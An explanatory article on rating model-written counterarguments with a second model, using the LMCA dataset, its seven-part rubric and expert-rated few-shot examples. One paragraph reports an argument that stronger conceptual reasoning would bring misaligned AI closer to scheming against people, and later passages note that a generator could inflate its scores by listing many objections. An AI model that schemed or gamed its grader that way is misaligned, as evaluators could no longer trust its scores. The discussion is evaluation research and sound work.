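# Evaluating the arguments a model writes by having a second model rate them against expert-rated examples

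## What the method measures and where it comes from

A language model is a program, trained on a very large body of text, that produces text in reply to text. These models can write arguments on almost any subject, and a researcher can have a second model grade those arguments. Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2026) describe one way to do this in *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index*. Most of them work at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, and they collaborated with the AI company Anthropic.

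Their case starts from a position, which is any text under attack, from a one-line claim to a long essay. Three counterarguments to it already exist, and human experts have rated all three. One model, the generator, writes a fourth. Another model, the model rater, then receives a rubric (written instructions that define each rating and its scale) along with the three earlier counterarguments and their ratings, and it rates the fourth. The text that a model receives is its prompt. Putting a few worked examples into the prompt, so that the model can follow them without further training, is few-shot prompting. Cooper and colleagues call the resulting ratings "fairly accurate" and attach no figure to the phrase. (Their papers mostly say "critique" for a counterargument.)

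The earlier counterarguments come from a dataset called Language Model Conceptual Argumentation, or LMCA. *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2025) includes one of its positions, an attempt to derive an "ought" from an "is". The first premise is that Aunt Dahlia believes Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline, and the second is that all of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs are true. The conclusion is that Bertie ought to marry Madeline. One counterargument is that the first premise already contains an "ought". This fails because the premise only reports what somebody believes, and three experts gave the counterargument overall ratings of 0, 0 and 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1. Another counterargument is that the hidden "ought" is in the second premise, because if all of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs are true, then people ought to do whatever she thinks they ought to do.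 The same experts rated this one 0.95, 1 and 1.

Both counterarguments begin with nearly the same words and reach the same verdict on the position, so a rater that considers only the verdict cannot distinguish them. Claude Opus 4, an Anthropic model, gave the failed reply a score of 0.9. According to Cooper and colleagues, few-shot prompting can make models reason much more thoroughly, which prevents some but not all mistakes of this kind.

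### Questions without an answer key

Most tests of language models compare an answer with a known correct one, which works for a sum or a piece of code. Cooper and colleagues built LMCA for what they call conceptual questions, where nobody has realistic access to the true answer and no method for settling the question is widely accepted, but people can still make progress by considering and debating arguments. One example is whether humans have free will. The definition excludes whether the Riemann conjecture is true and whether some chemical causes cancer, because mathematicians and scientists have agreed ways of working on those questions.

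Many subjects include both kinds of question. In voting theory, for example, a proof can settle whether a set of axioms is contradictory, but which properties a voting rule should have is a conceptual question. An early announcement of the dataset, *Conceptual reasoning dataset v0.1 available*, also counts forecasts of the far future and many AI safety questions as conceptual.

The team is interested in the subject because much of the work of reducing AI risk consists of tasks that no experiment or proof can check. Models tend to be worse at these tasks because developers train them with abundant data and reliable feedback. In October 2026 Redwood Research published *A basic case for accelerating conceptual reasoning capabilities*, a post by Cooper, Oesterheld and Chi Nguyen. A month later, williawa (2026) disputed the aim on the forum LessWrong. *A Basic Case Against Differentially Accelerating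 Conceptual Reasoning* argues that weakness at this kind of reasoning is a large part of what keeps current AI systems safe, and that removing it would bring misaligned systems closer to scheming against people. The dispute is about whether anyone should improve the ability, and both sides would still need a way to measure it.

Cooper and colleagues base their approach to testing without correct answers on two theses. The first is that, on philosophical issues, assessing an argument is easier and less contentious than assessing a final conclusion. The second is that assessing an argument is easier still in context, alongside the surrounding claims, theories and other arguments.

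In their example, Alice proposes utilitarianism, the view that the right action is the one that produces the most good overall. Bob could reply that judging actions by consequences alone is not compelling, and point to the trolley problem, a family of thought experiments in which people's moral reactions seem to depend on more than the outcome. Or he could reply that utilitarianism runs into problems when the quantities of good are infinite.

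We can say a lot about these two replies without deciding whether utilitarianism is true. Both are sensible if Alice has not already addressed them. The second is nearly irrelevant if she has limited her claim to finite cases, and a bare version of the first is weak if she has already discussed the theory's counterintuitive recommendations. The first challenges a more central part of the theory but will always rely on intuition, while Bob can make the second very hard to dispute.

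Cooper and colleagues admit that they can give little theoretical justification for the theses. They rely instead on the everyday observation that philosophers have settled few of their large debates, yet both sides often agree on which arguments matter, and textbooks teach those arguments. They also have to assume that assessing arguments helps people reach better conclusions. In support, they note that people typically construct and weigh arguments when forming a philosophical view.

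Cooper and colleagues raise the objection to their own method that rating an argument sometimes requires judging the contested conclusion itself. A position may depend entirely on the claim that God exists, or that one should take only one box in Newcomb's problem (a puzzle in decision theory about a choice that someone has predicted in advance). If the counterargument simply denies that claim, the rater has to take a side on it.

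Appeals to intuition cause a milder form of the same problem. One position in LMCA is that lack of money does not make a person less free, because only active interference by others can do that. The counterargument is that it would be odd to call a person born without legs free to walk, but a person whose government removed their legs at birth unfree to walk. Four experts gave this counterargument overall ratings of 0.35, 0.70, 0.70 and 0.78, and a large disagreement remained after they discussed it.

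The text being rated also does not always supply the context a rater needs. Another position compares selecting an embryo that will become a deaf child with deafening a newborn. The counterargument appeals to person-affecting views, on which an act is wrong only if it makes some particular person worse off. Many people find such views attractive at first sight, but philosophers have well-known arguments against them. It was unclear whether experts should rate the counterargument as it appears at first sight or with those arguments in mind. The raters tried to balance the two, but did not always do so in the same way. Cooper and colleagues say cases like this support their thesis about context, because a position with more background would have made clear what a rater may assume.

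Differences over what a text meant caused far more disagreement among the raters than contested conclusions did. In one case, raters with opposite views of a counterargument's conclusion largely agreed on its strength. This is the right sort of evidence for judging the objection, but there is not much of it. Six people did all the rating for the 2025 paper, and Cooper and colleagues acknowledge that other raters might have produced different results. The first thesis looks sound for counterarguments whose fault lies in the logic, like the two about Aunt Dahlia, but it is less secure for those that depend on the reader sharing an intuition.

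### Judging arguments and writing them

A model can be good at conceptual argument by recognising good counterarguments or by writing them. It may have one ability without the other. For example, it might recognise that an objection is decisive when shown it, but never produce that objection unaided.

LMCA directly measures the first ability, evaluating arguments. Researchers show a model the existing counterarguments, ask it to rate them and compare its ratings with the experts' ratings, which serve as the answer key. This is the only use of LMCA that currently counts towards the Conceptual Reasoning Index. LMCA makes up 60 per cent of the index, and tests of logical consistency and of decision theory make up 20 per cent each. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress and republishes the LMCA results, also describes the benchmark as a measure of how well models evaluate arguments.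 Cooper and colleagues hope to add a measure of writing to the index later.

Writing is harder to score because no expert has yet rated the new counterarguments. Cooper and colleagues put the average at about 5 to 15 minutes per rating for a short position and a short counterargument, and *Conceptual reasoning dataset v0.1 available* reports that some pairs took more than half an hour. If a generator wrote one counterargument to each of the 560 positions that LMCA held in August 2026, an expert would need about 47 to 140 hours to rate them, even at the speed for short texts. The expert would have to start again for each new generator or prompt.

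The model rater does this work instead. The team was already using model raters in a similar role when it announced version 0.1 of the dataset. It had just begun to look for prompts that make models write better counterarguments, and found that the dataset and its model raters sped up the search. With a model rater, a generator's score depends on the rater as well as the generator. If the rater overrates a certain kind of bad argument, a generator that produces that kind will look better than it is.

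### What LMCA contains

The dataset has grown, and published descriptions of it give different sizes.

| Description | Positions | Counterarguments | Expert ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooper and colleagues, paper dated September 2025 | 442 | 951 | 1,458 |
| Cooper and colleagues, index post of August 2026 | 560 | 1,461 | 2,140 |

The version 0.1 announcement gives a figure between the two, with over 1,000 rated counterarguments, of which the team was willing to share about 500. LMCA is not public, so researchers have to request access. *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026), which comes from outside the team, describes LMCA as 287 positions with 763 counterarguments, all written by humans. Those figures would fit a partial copy without the model-written texts.

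The method needs several rated examples for each position, but many positions in LMCA have few. In the 2025 version, 163 of the 442 positions had only one rated counterargument, and the average was a little over two. By August 2026 the average had risen to about 2.6, so the case with three rated examples has slightly more than is typical. Cooper and colleagues also note that many positions had only bad counterarguments. For those positions, the rated examples can show a model rater what earns a low rating but not what earns a high one.

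Emery Cooper, a researcher who works on conceptual questions, provided nearly all the ratings that serve as the standard. She rated 946 of the 951 counterarguments in the 2025 version and 1,445 of the 1,461 in the later one. Other researchers rated smaller shares, partly to check her ratings. Raters score each counterargument on seven qualities, the last of which is its overall quality.

For the 2025 version, the team adapted 168 positions from books and took 108 from magazines, blogs and online forums. Models wrote most of the text of another 68. Volunteers' philosophy coursework was the source of 41 and other datasets were the source of 28, and the team wrote 27 by hand. The borrowed material includes speeches from competitive debates, such as six positions on the legality of surrogacy from a Catalan debate tournament. The topics include AI safety, decision theory, ethics, philosophy of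 mind and politics. When version 0.1 was announced, only a small minority of the items dealt with AI safety or decision theory, the fields the team cares about most.

Models wrote 478 of the 951 counterarguments in the 2025 version. The team generated a large number, had its best model raters score them all, and added those on which the raters disagreed, to collect cases that are difficult for the best models. It also added some that these raters had scored highly, whether or not the scores were deserved. People then made the final selection by hand, choosing for variety and interest.

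*Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge*, a post on a model fine-tuned with LMCA's ratings, notes that because of this selection, the dataset's weak model-written counterarguments are to some extent the ones that model raters are likely to overrate. It describes the effect as fairly weak. New model-written counterarguments haven't been selected this way, so a model rater may rate them somewhat more accurately than its results on LMCA's model-written texts suggest.

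A second feature of the dataset could instead make a model rater look better than it is. Model-written counterarguments in LMCA are disproportionately weak, while the long ones that the team wrote itself are almost always strong and have a recognisable style. Cooper and colleagues therefore suspect that a model rater could do well on the dataset by recognising who wrote each text rather than judging its quality. (The human raters did not see the source of a text either, but they could often guess when a model had written it.) That shortcut doesn't help when the task is to compare generators, because a model has written every text. A model rater that relied on it would score well on LMCA but have little ability to tell a strong model-written counterargument from a weak one.

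## The rubric by which a counterargument is rated

Cooper and colleagues define a strong counterargument in a rubric, which they print in an appendix to the 2025 paper. The rubric is several pages long and defines seven ratings, each from 0 to 1.

| Rating | What it measures | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centrality | How much the position depends on the claims under attack | They are completely unimportant to it | It would be meaningfully weaker without them | It would collapse without them |
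| Strength | How far the counterargument refutes those claims | It does not weaken them at all | It weakens them substantially | It refutes them completely |
| Correctness | How much of the counterargument is true | Every statement is wrong | Half the statements are wrong | No statement is wrong |
| Clarity | How well a reader can pin down the meaning after some effort | The meaning is nearly impossible to make out | The general direction is visible, but the text is vague or ambiguous | The text is reasonably precise |
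| Dead weight | How much of the text contributes nothing to the argument | None | About half | All |
| Single issue | Whether the text keeps to one objection | It clearly makes several independent objections | No fixed meaning; scores between 0 and 1 are for unclear cases or a brief mention of another issue | It makes one objection |
| Overall | How good the counterargument is, all things considered | It poses no real problem, or makes no sense | It poses a significant problem, or refutes the position but has major faults | It refutes the position and is otherwise of high quality |

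A high number is not always good. The best score for dead weight is 0, and the single-issue rating describes only the shape of a counterargument, not its quality.

Some of the names also have narrower meanings than in ordinary use. Clarity has little to do with how easy a text is to read, so a dense but rigorous proof would generally score 1. Dead weight excludes ordinary wordiness and bad arguments, since even a fallacy is an attempt to argue. A typical example of dead weight is complaining that a position ignores the complexities of an issue, without saying which ones or why they matter.

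For correctness, raters weight each error by its importance to the counterargument, not to the position. So a text that spends half its length on a false thesis irrelevant to the position scores much lower on correctness. Raters check logical and mathematical claims where this is practical, but empirical claims only where it is easy. If they remain unsure whether a claim is true, they use the probability they assign to it. When the claim is that something is intuitive, they combine their own reaction with a guess about the average person's.

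A counterargument can be entirely correct and still useless, for example if it only makes trivial complaints. But under the rubric, one with zero correctness always has zero strength.

### Centrality and strength

If the position is a single sentence, a centrality of *p* means that refuting the attacked claims would reduce belief in the position from 1 to 1 − *p* in someone who fully believed it. If the position is an argument, a centrality of *p* means that refuting those claims would remove a proportion *p* of the argument's effect on the person's beliefs. A strength of *p* means that the counterargument would reduce belief in the attacked claims from 1 to 1 − *p* in someone who had found them compelling.

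The rubric illustrates centrality with a position in which X and Y are independent, each is 50 per cent likely, and either would be enough for Z. Z is therefore 75 per cent likely, because the chance that X and Y are both false is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. If X is false, only Y can support Z, and the probability of Z falls to 50 per cent. That is a loss of 25 points out of 75, so a counterargument against X alone has a centrality of about 1/3. A counterargument against both X and Y has a centrality of 1. If Y were certain in the position and X only a minor hedge, a counterargument against X would have a centrality close to 0.

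Suppose that a counterargument attacks both X and Y but refutes only X. Its centrality is still 1. Raters find its strength by dividing the centrality of the part that succeeds by the centrality of the whole attack, which gives 1/3. Another counterargument might attack only X and refute it, with a centrality of 1/3 and a strength of 1. Multiplying centrality by strength gives 1/3 for both counterarguments, as it should, because they do the same damage to the position. The product is the proportion of the position that a counterargument refutes.

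The product also avoids a problem with the two separate ratings. A counterargument is rarely explicit about exactly which claims it attacks, so the ratings depend on which claims the rater thinks it attacks. Cooper and colleagues illustrate this with approval voting, in which people can vote for as many candidates as they like. Someone might reply to a defence of the system that it fails a certain criterion, and that this criterion is extremely important. Suppose that approval voting does fail the criterion, but that the criterion isn't important at all. One rater might see a weak attack on a major claim, because the reply fails to show that approval voting lacks something important. Another might see a strong attack on a minor claim, because the reply does show that the system fails the criterion, which matters little.

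Cooper and colleagues found this ambiguity in so many cases that they compare raters only on the product of centrality and strength, and do not try to resolve disagreements about either rating alone. They kept the two ratings separate in the rubric because this helped raters think about a counterargument and understand each other's scores. *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, which uses a condensed version of the rubric, also scores models on the product alone.

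LMCA contains a defence of approval voting that lists among its advantages that people can express their preferences honestly without voting strategically. The counterargument describes a voter, Alice, who likes candidates A and B almost equally and hates C. Her most honest vote would be for both A and B. But if she is confident that C will lose and worries that B might beat A, she should vote only for A, so she still has to think strategically. The products below are calculated from four experts' ratings of this counterargument.

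| Rater | Centrality | Strength | Centrality × strength | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emery Cooper | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.34 | 0.35 |
| Lukas Finnveden | 0.34 | 0.94 | 0.32 | 0.35 |
| Chi Nguyen | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.28 | 0.27 |
| Caspar Oesterheld | 0.33 | 0.63 | 0.21 | 0.29 |

Cooper and Finnveden seem to disagree considerably about strength, but their products are almost the same, as one would expect if Finnveden had in mind a narrower target that the counterargument refutes more fully. Oesterheld's product is well below the others, but all four raters agree that the counterargument refutes roughly a fifth to a third of the position. That seems reasonable for a good objection to one of several advantages.

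### The overall rating

Raters start the overall rating with the product of centrality and strength, then adjust it for insight, clarity, errors and irrelevant material. The rubric gives no formula for the adjustment, but it does indicate the rough size. Insight and good writing might raise a middling counterargument from 0.5 to 0.6, while unclear writing and many errors might lower a perfect refutation from 1 to 0.5.

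The approval voting counterargument needed little adjustment because all four experts rated it near 1 for correctness and clarity and found no dead weight. The two replies to the argument about Aunt Dahlia are even simpler, because one has a product close to 0 and the other has a product close to 1.

The Aunt Dahlia argument is an attempted counterexample to a rule that philosophers trace to David Hume. As Singer (2015) explains the rule in *Mind the Is-Ought Gap*, people can't properly infer what ought to be the case from purely descriptive premises without adding a premise that bridges the two. According to both replies, the argument is logically valid, but one of its supposedly descriptive premises already contains an "ought". If so, the argument fails entirely as a counterexample, so all three experts gave both replies a centrality of 1. The replies differ only in which premise they object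 to.

Pigden (2025), in a review of Gillian Russell's book *Barriers to Entailment*, describes a test from logic that can help decide between them. If we keep the ordinary facts fixed and change only what ought to be the case, a true descriptive sentence stays true, but a normative one can become false.

Suppose Bertie ought not to marry Madeline. Aunt Dahlia can still believe that he ought to, so the premise about her belief remains true and is descriptive. The reply that places an "ought" in that premise is mistaken, and the experts rated its strength 0, 0 and 0.10. But the premise that all of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs are true is now false, because her belief about Bertie is wrong. This second premise links "is" to "ought", and all three experts gave the reply that identifies it a strength of 1.

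The overall ratings follow almost directly from the products, which are 0, 0 and 0.10 for the failed reply and 1 from every expert for the successful one. Only Oesterheld gave the successful reply slightly less than 1 overall, and he had also marked it down to 0.90 for clarity. (Claude Opus 4 gave the failed reply a centrality of 1, as the experts did, so its mistake was about strength.)

Even here, the experts did not follow the rubric perfectly. Two of them gave the failed reply a correctness of 0, which is supposed to mean that every statement in it is wrong, but the reply correctly says that the Aunt Dahlia argument is valid. Its false claim about the premise matters more, so it deserves a low score, but not zero. One of the two, Nguyen, also gave the reply a strength of 0.10, although zero correctness should always mean zero strength. These slips hardly affect the overall ratings. Cooper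 and colleagues report that large disagreements about correctness often arose because raters estimated the proportion of true claims by eye and misjudged it, and that these disagreements were usually easy to resolve.

### Rules for hard cases

Many disputes about an argument are about what its author meant, so raters are supposed to read both texts somewhat literally and add as little as possible. For example, a position might be only that the single transferable vote, in which voters rank candidates, is more resistant to tactical voting than first-past-the-post. A reply that it is more likely to elect extreme candidates would have a centrality of 0. People who hold the position may well think that the single transferable vote is the better system, but the position does not include that conclusion.

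Raters also consider how strong a claim the position makes. In another of the rubric's examples, the position is that an AI agent's ability to remember everything makes it potentially very dangerous. The reply is that such an agent isn't necessarily dangerous, with an example of one that remembers a lot and is fairly harmless. If the example works, the reply has reasonably high strength, because it refutes the claim that a perfect memory always makes an agent dangerous. But its centrality is very low, because the position doesn't include that claim.

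A position read literally can still have more than one plausible meaning. Raters then score the counterargument mainly on the plausible reading where it does worst. If two readings are equally plausible and the counterargument refutes only one, it gets a very low score rather than half marks. If the reading it refutes is much more plausible, it gets an intermediate score, though raters still give the other reading somewhat more weight than its probability. To score highly against an ambiguous position, a counterargument often has to refute several versions of it.

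Raters also lower the strength rating somewhat if a minor and obvious change to the position would avoid the objection. They make an exception for positions that propose a method or an experiment. For example, a counterargument that finds a loophole in a technique for aligning AI should still get a high score, even if the loophole is easy to close.

Some objections are true and relevant but already "priced in", meaning that anyone who might write the position would obviously know them. Suppose the position is that we should pursue a policy because it has a certain advantage. The reply that the policy could have downsides, without naming any, would probably get a strength of 0, because everybody knows that policies can have downsides. The same reply would do better against the position that we should pursue a policy *whenever* it has this advantage, because whoever wrote that may have overlooked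 that downsides could outweigh the advantage.

A counterargument that only disagrees also scores badly. If the position is that only 10 per cent of people have some property, and that this isn't many, a reply that 10 per cent is quite a lot needs to explain why it is a lot in this context. A counterargument that only complains that the position doesn't justify its claims should generally score 0. Naming a specific unjustified claim still scores low unless the claim is obviously suspect. Giving reasons why the claim is false scores much higher.

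Appeals to authority do not add to a counterargument's strength. For example, saying that most philosophers reject dualism, the view that the mind is distinct from the body, does not weaken an argument for it. The reply would need to give an argument against dualism. A confident tone does not add strength either. If the reasons are the same, "X is wrong" and "X may not hold" are equally strong, although the bolder version may score lower on correctness.

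The rules are more lenient about errors. Adding a mistaken example to a sound argument usually lowers correctness but not strength. Even if 90 per cent of a counterargument is wrong arguments, its product should generally be the same as if it had made only the one correct argument. The exception is when an addition changes the meaning of the rest, as when a later sentence shows that a promising point was really a different and worse one.

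This leniency makes sense if strength measures the damage to a position, since adding a bad argument does not undo a good one. But it also means that a generator could raise its product by listing many objections, since only one has to work. Only the adjustment for errors in the overall rating counts against this strategy, and the rater decides how large that adjustment is.

### Where the rubric leaves room for judgement

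The scale for strength is least precise in the middle. Between about 0.2 and 0.8, Cooper and colleagues sometimes found no concrete reason for differences of less than 0.3, even after discussing them. Near the ends of the scale, even the difference between 0.01 and 0.1 usually came from a clear consideration or a different interpretation. The difference between a 0.45 and a 0.6 may therefore mean little. *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* allows for this uncertainty by penalizing its model much less for a rating close to the expert's than for a distant one.

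The rule about objections that a position already takes into account works well for trivial points but is harder to apply to serious ones. One position in LMCA is that the state should make every residential district match the country's ethnic proportions, if necessary by relocating households. The counterargument is that people have a right to choose where and with whom they live, and that planners should not override it even for the sake of equality. All four raters gave this a centrality of 1, but their strength ratings were 0.20, 0.45, 0.50 and 0.70. They disagreed about how far the position already takes the objection into account, and still disagreed widely after discussion. Anyone who proposes forced relocation presumably knows that it restricts people's freedom, but may still have given that freedom too little weight. The rubric does not settle how much credit a counterargument deserves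 for emphasizing it.

It can be unclear what a longer position concludes. For example, the raters considered a blog post by Oesterheld about anthropics, the study of what people should infer from facts about their own existence and situation. They debated whether the post concluded only that anthropics still matters to people sympathetic to a pragmatist view, or also that the pragmatist view is compelling. The centrality of an attack on pragmatism depends heavily on the answer.

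Background knowledge causes a similar problem, as in the case of the deaf embryo and person-affecting views. The rubric partly addresses this, because a counterargument rated 0.5 should not have "an extremely obvious response", but it does not specify which audience the rater should have in mind. For example, one argument against person-affecting views is that people who hold them would accept a series of bets that is certain to lose them money. Philosophers may know this argument well, but most readers would never think of it. Cooper and colleagues say they may add more precise guidance.

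Vague texts are a more serious problem for rating a generator, because they are especially common among model-written counterarguments. A text may hint at an objection that the rater recognises as good, and the rater then has to decide whether the text actually makes it. According to Cooper and colleagues, models occasionally seem to make a correct point "by accident", and the text that follows reveals a lack of understanding. A generous rater would give the text credit for an argument that the rater had mostly supplied.

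The paper cites the approval voting counterargument as an example of this, because its opening point is correct but its illustration is wrong and confusing. That is hard to reconcile with the published ratings, which are at least 0.96 for correctness and 0.94 for clarity, so the remark may refer to a different text. The general problem is plausible even without the example. Clarity ratings only partly address it, and Cooper and colleagues concede that the rubric does not reliably capture the judgement that a text is clearly unsatisfactory. They suggest using more positions that require a detailed counterargument, because a simple point is much easier than a sophisticated one to read into a vague text.

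Raters are also supposed to ignore whether an objection is new to them. If they already know it, or think of it while reading the position, they should imagine that they had not yet considered any objections and ask how much this one would change their mind. Without this rule, experts would underrate the best-known objections, which are often well known because they are good. But the rule also lets a generator score as highly by repeating a textbook objection as by finding one that nobody has made before. Insight can raise the overall rating a little, but none of the seven ratings measures originality.

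## How a new counterargument is generated and rated

Cooper and colleagues describe the whole method in one paragraph of their August 2026 post. They give the order of the main steps, but not the wording of the prompts, the number of runs or how ratings are turned into a score for the generator. They have written more about how models rate the counterarguments already in LMCA, and much of that process would work for new ones too. The table separates what these sources document from what is reconstructed.

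| Step | Documented by | Reconstruction |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Choose a position with several rated counterarguments | Cooper and colleagues, August 2026 post | How many are enough |
| 2. Ask the generator for a new counterargument | Cooper and colleagues, August 2026 post | The wording, and that the generator sees only the position |
| 3. Give the model rater the rubric, the rated examples and the new text | Cooper and colleagues, August 2026 post | The layout and the order of the examples |
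| 4. Ask for reasoning first and ratings afterwards | Cooper and colleagues, 2025 paper, for existing counterarguments | That new ones get the same format |
| 5. Repeat the rating and take the average | *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge*, for existing counterarguments | The number of runs for new ones |
| 6. Average over positions | Nobody | The whole step |

### Writing the new counterargument

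The generator's prompt can be very short. It could contain the position and a request to refute it as fully as possible, which is the aim of counterarguments in LMCA according to *Conceptual reasoning dataset v0.1 available*. The team also offered to share prompts that make models write better counterarguments, but described them as half-baked.

A generator that sees the earlier counterarguments can avoid repeating them, but it can also copy the best one. For example, it could get a rating near 1 just by rewording the successful reply to the Aunt Dahlia argument. The reconstruction therefore assumes that the generator sees only the position, which prevents copying.

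A similar question is whether to show the generator the rubric. A generator that knows the rubric can leave out material that adds nothing and attack the claims that the position most depends on. But it may also list as many objections as it can, since failed ones lower its score only slightly. Either choice is reasonable, but every generator in a comparison needs the same prompt. Otherwise a difference in scores could come from the prompts rather than the models.

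### The prompt for the model rater

Cooper and colleagues print a baseline prompt for rating the counterarguments already in LMCA. It contains the position, the counterargument, the rubric's passage on the overall rating, and instructions to think step by step and finish with a single number in a machine-readable format. It includes no rated examples and no definitions of the other six ratings.

The prompt for a new counterargument must also include the full rubric and the rated examples. The shortened illustration below uses the Aunt Dahlia argument. The ratings are the ones Emery Cooper gave the two replies in LMCA, but the wording and the new counterargument are invented.

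> Please rate the new counterargument to the position below, using this rubric of seven ratings from 0 to 1. [The full rubric goes here.]
>
> POSITION: An "ought" can follow from an "is". Premise 1: Aunt Dahlia believes that Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline. Premise 2: She has only true beliefs. Conclusion: Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline. Both premises are descriptive, and the argument is valid.
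>
> RATED EXAMPLE: The argument is valid, but there is already an "ought" in Premise 1, so nothing bridges the gap.
> Centrality 1, strength 0, correctness 0, clarity 1, dead weight 0, single issue 1, overall 0.
>
> RATED EXAMPLE: The argument is valid, but only if Premise 2 implies that people ought to do whatever Aunt Dahlia thinks they ought to do. That is a normative claim.
> Centrality 1, strength 1, correctness 1, clarity 1, dead weight 0, single issue 1, overall 1.
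>
> NEW COUNTERARGUMENT: Premise 2 is false, because nobody has only true beliefs. An argument with a false premise proves nothing, so this one cannot take us from "is" to "ought".
>
> Think step by step, then give the seven ratings.

The invented counterargument is bad because the position requires the argument to be valid and the premises to be descriptive, but doesn't require them to be true. An expert who followed the rubric would probably give the counterargument a centrality near 0, and therefore an overall rating near 0, even while agreeing that nobody has only true beliefs.

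The examples could help a model rater reach the same result. Both replies accept that the argument is valid and dispute only whether its premises are descriptive, and the expert gave both a centrality of 1. A careful rater could conclude that the position depends on whether the premises are descriptive. But the examples could also mislead a careless rater. The new counterargument places the fault in Premise 2, as the successful reply does, so a rater that copied the rating of the most similar example would give the new text a rating close to 1.

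### Reasoning before the rating

The baseline prompt asks for reasoning before the number so that the reasoning can influence the number. This order doesn't always work best. *On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning* (2026) describes a much simpler task, in which a model scored short continuations of text from 0 to 2. Its scores agreed better with those of people when it gave the score first and the explanation afterwards. Since the researchers needed only the scores, they could drop the explanation, which cut the output from about 150 tokens to 10 per judgement. (A token is a word or part of a word.)

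That result probably doesn't apply to conceptual arguments. A reader can often tell immediately whether a sentence is about animals, but has to work out whether "all of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs are true" is a descriptive claim. *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* found somewhat lower errors on LMCA when models reasoned first.

The rating model also needs enough tokens to finish its reasoning. In *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, models rated LMCA's counterarguments with a condensed rubric and a limit of 1,024 tokens per response. This was enough for the Gemma models, but most responses from Qwen3.8-27B broke off mid-reasoning. The researchers raised the limit to 4,096 tokens and reran the Qwen models on a subset of 118 positions. Epoch AI reports that the published LMCA results used the maximum available token limit and reasoning effort. Similar settings make sense for rating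 new counterarguments, particularly if rated examples lead to longer reasoning.

### Repeated runs and the final score

A model normally chooses its words with some randomness, so it can rate the same text differently on different runs. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) had models score each response ten times, and at least one score in five differed from the most frequent score for that response. The models rated whole responses with nothing to compare them to, so the figure may differ for a rater with a long rubric and rated examples.

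Averaging several runs reduces this variation. If the runs' random errors are independent, averaging *n* runs divides the typical random error by √*n*, so three runs reduce it by about 42 per cent and nine runs by about 67 per cent. *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* averages three runs for the Claude models that it uses for comparison, and mentions the cost of repeated runs as a drawback of the standard procedure. Rating one new counterargument to each of LMCA's 560 positions three times requires 1,680 ratings, and each prompt has to include the rubric, which is several pages long.

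Averaging doesn't remove an error that the rater makes every time. If a model always wrongly accepts the claim that Premise 1 contains an "ought", its average over a hundred runs will be just as wrong as a single rating. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026) cites a study in which two small models gave highly repeatable scores that correlated only weakly with those of a panel of people. Disagreement among the people could explain such a result, but *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026) largely rules this out for its own comparison of two small models with nine human raters, whose ratings had an average pairwise correlation of 0.967. LMCA's experts agree less closely, so when a model's rating differs from one expert's, it is harder to tell which is wrong.

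The last step is to turn the ratings into a score for the generator. The simplest way is to average the runs for each counterargument, then average the results over all positions. If the generator writes several counterarguments to some positions, their ratings should first be averaged within each position, so that every position counts equally. Cooper and colleagues average errors the same way when they test model raters.

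### What rated examples can add to the rubric

A rubric has to work for every position, so it can't specify what a particular position means, but rated examples can partly do this. For example, the raters of Oesterheld's blog post about anthropics were unsure whether its conclusion included the claim that pragmatism is compelling. If the prompt contains an attack on pragmatism that an expert rated high for centrality, the model rater can infer that the expert thought the conclusion included that claim. In the deaf embryo case, an expert's rating of the appeal to person-affecting views would indicate how much philosophical background to assume.

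LMCA's experts had a similar advantage because, by default, they rated the counterarguments to one position one after another, so they could interpret the position consistently. A model that receives a single counterargument without examples has to interpret the position from scratch, and may interpret it differently from one prompt to the next.

Examples also show the rating model how high experts' ratings tend to be. The average overall rating in the 2025 version of LMCA is a bit over 0.3, so a model that rates a typical counterargument 0.6 is rating too high, even if it ranks the counterarguments correctly. This may not matter when testing whether a model can tell better counterarguments from worse ones, but it matters when rating new ones. Cooper and colleagues point out that someone who wants to know whether a model can write a very strong counterargument needs a rating of 0.9 to mean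 roughly what it would mean from an expert.

*Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* notes that LMCA has few expert comments to accompany the ratings, so a model rater usually sees the strength an expert gave an example but not the reason for it. The reason is easy to work out for the failed reply about Aunt Dahlia, which got a strength of 0, but hard for a counterargument with a strength of 0.45.

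It also matters whose ratings the prompt includes. Four experts gave the objection to forced relocation overall ratings of 0.13, 0.40, 0.45 and 0.70. Including the 0.13 would teach the model that appealing to people's freedom to choose where they live is a weak objection to this position, while including the 0.70 would teach it almost the opposite. The average is 0.42, but that may not be a rating any expert could justify. Emery Cooper's ratings are the most practical choice because she rated nearly everything. Using them throughout would at least hold every generator to the same standard, though that standard would reflect only her judgment.

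### Whether examples improve the reasoning

Claude Opus 4 gave the failed reply about Aunt Dahlia a 0.9, which Cooper and colleagues consider a fairly typical mistake. The model reached a wrong conclusion after little reasoning. It identified Premise 1 as a description of somebody's belief, but concluded that the premise "smuggles in" a normative claim through the content of that belief. Its reasoning did not address whether reporting a belief amounts to endorsing it.

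Few-shot prompting prevents some of these mistakes, but another way of getting models to reason more did not reliably work. Many models have a "thinking" mode, in which they produce long reasoning before they answer. Cooper and colleagues found that this mode sometimes improved ratings and sometimes made them worse, usually by a small amount. Their best guess is that developers train it mainly on mathematics and coding, and that the benefit does not extend to conceptual questions. Rated examples might help by giving the model something specific to explain. A strength of 0 beside a plausible-sounding reply gives the rater a reason to look for the flaw, and it may then look for flaws in the new text too.

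That explanation is speculative. The 2025 paper gives no figures for the effect of examples, and its rankings of models use the baseline prompt, which has none. To measure the effect, researchers could take a counterargument that an expert has already rated and have the model rate it as if it were new, with the other counterarguments to the same position as examples. They could then compare the model's rating with the expert's and repeat the test without the examples.

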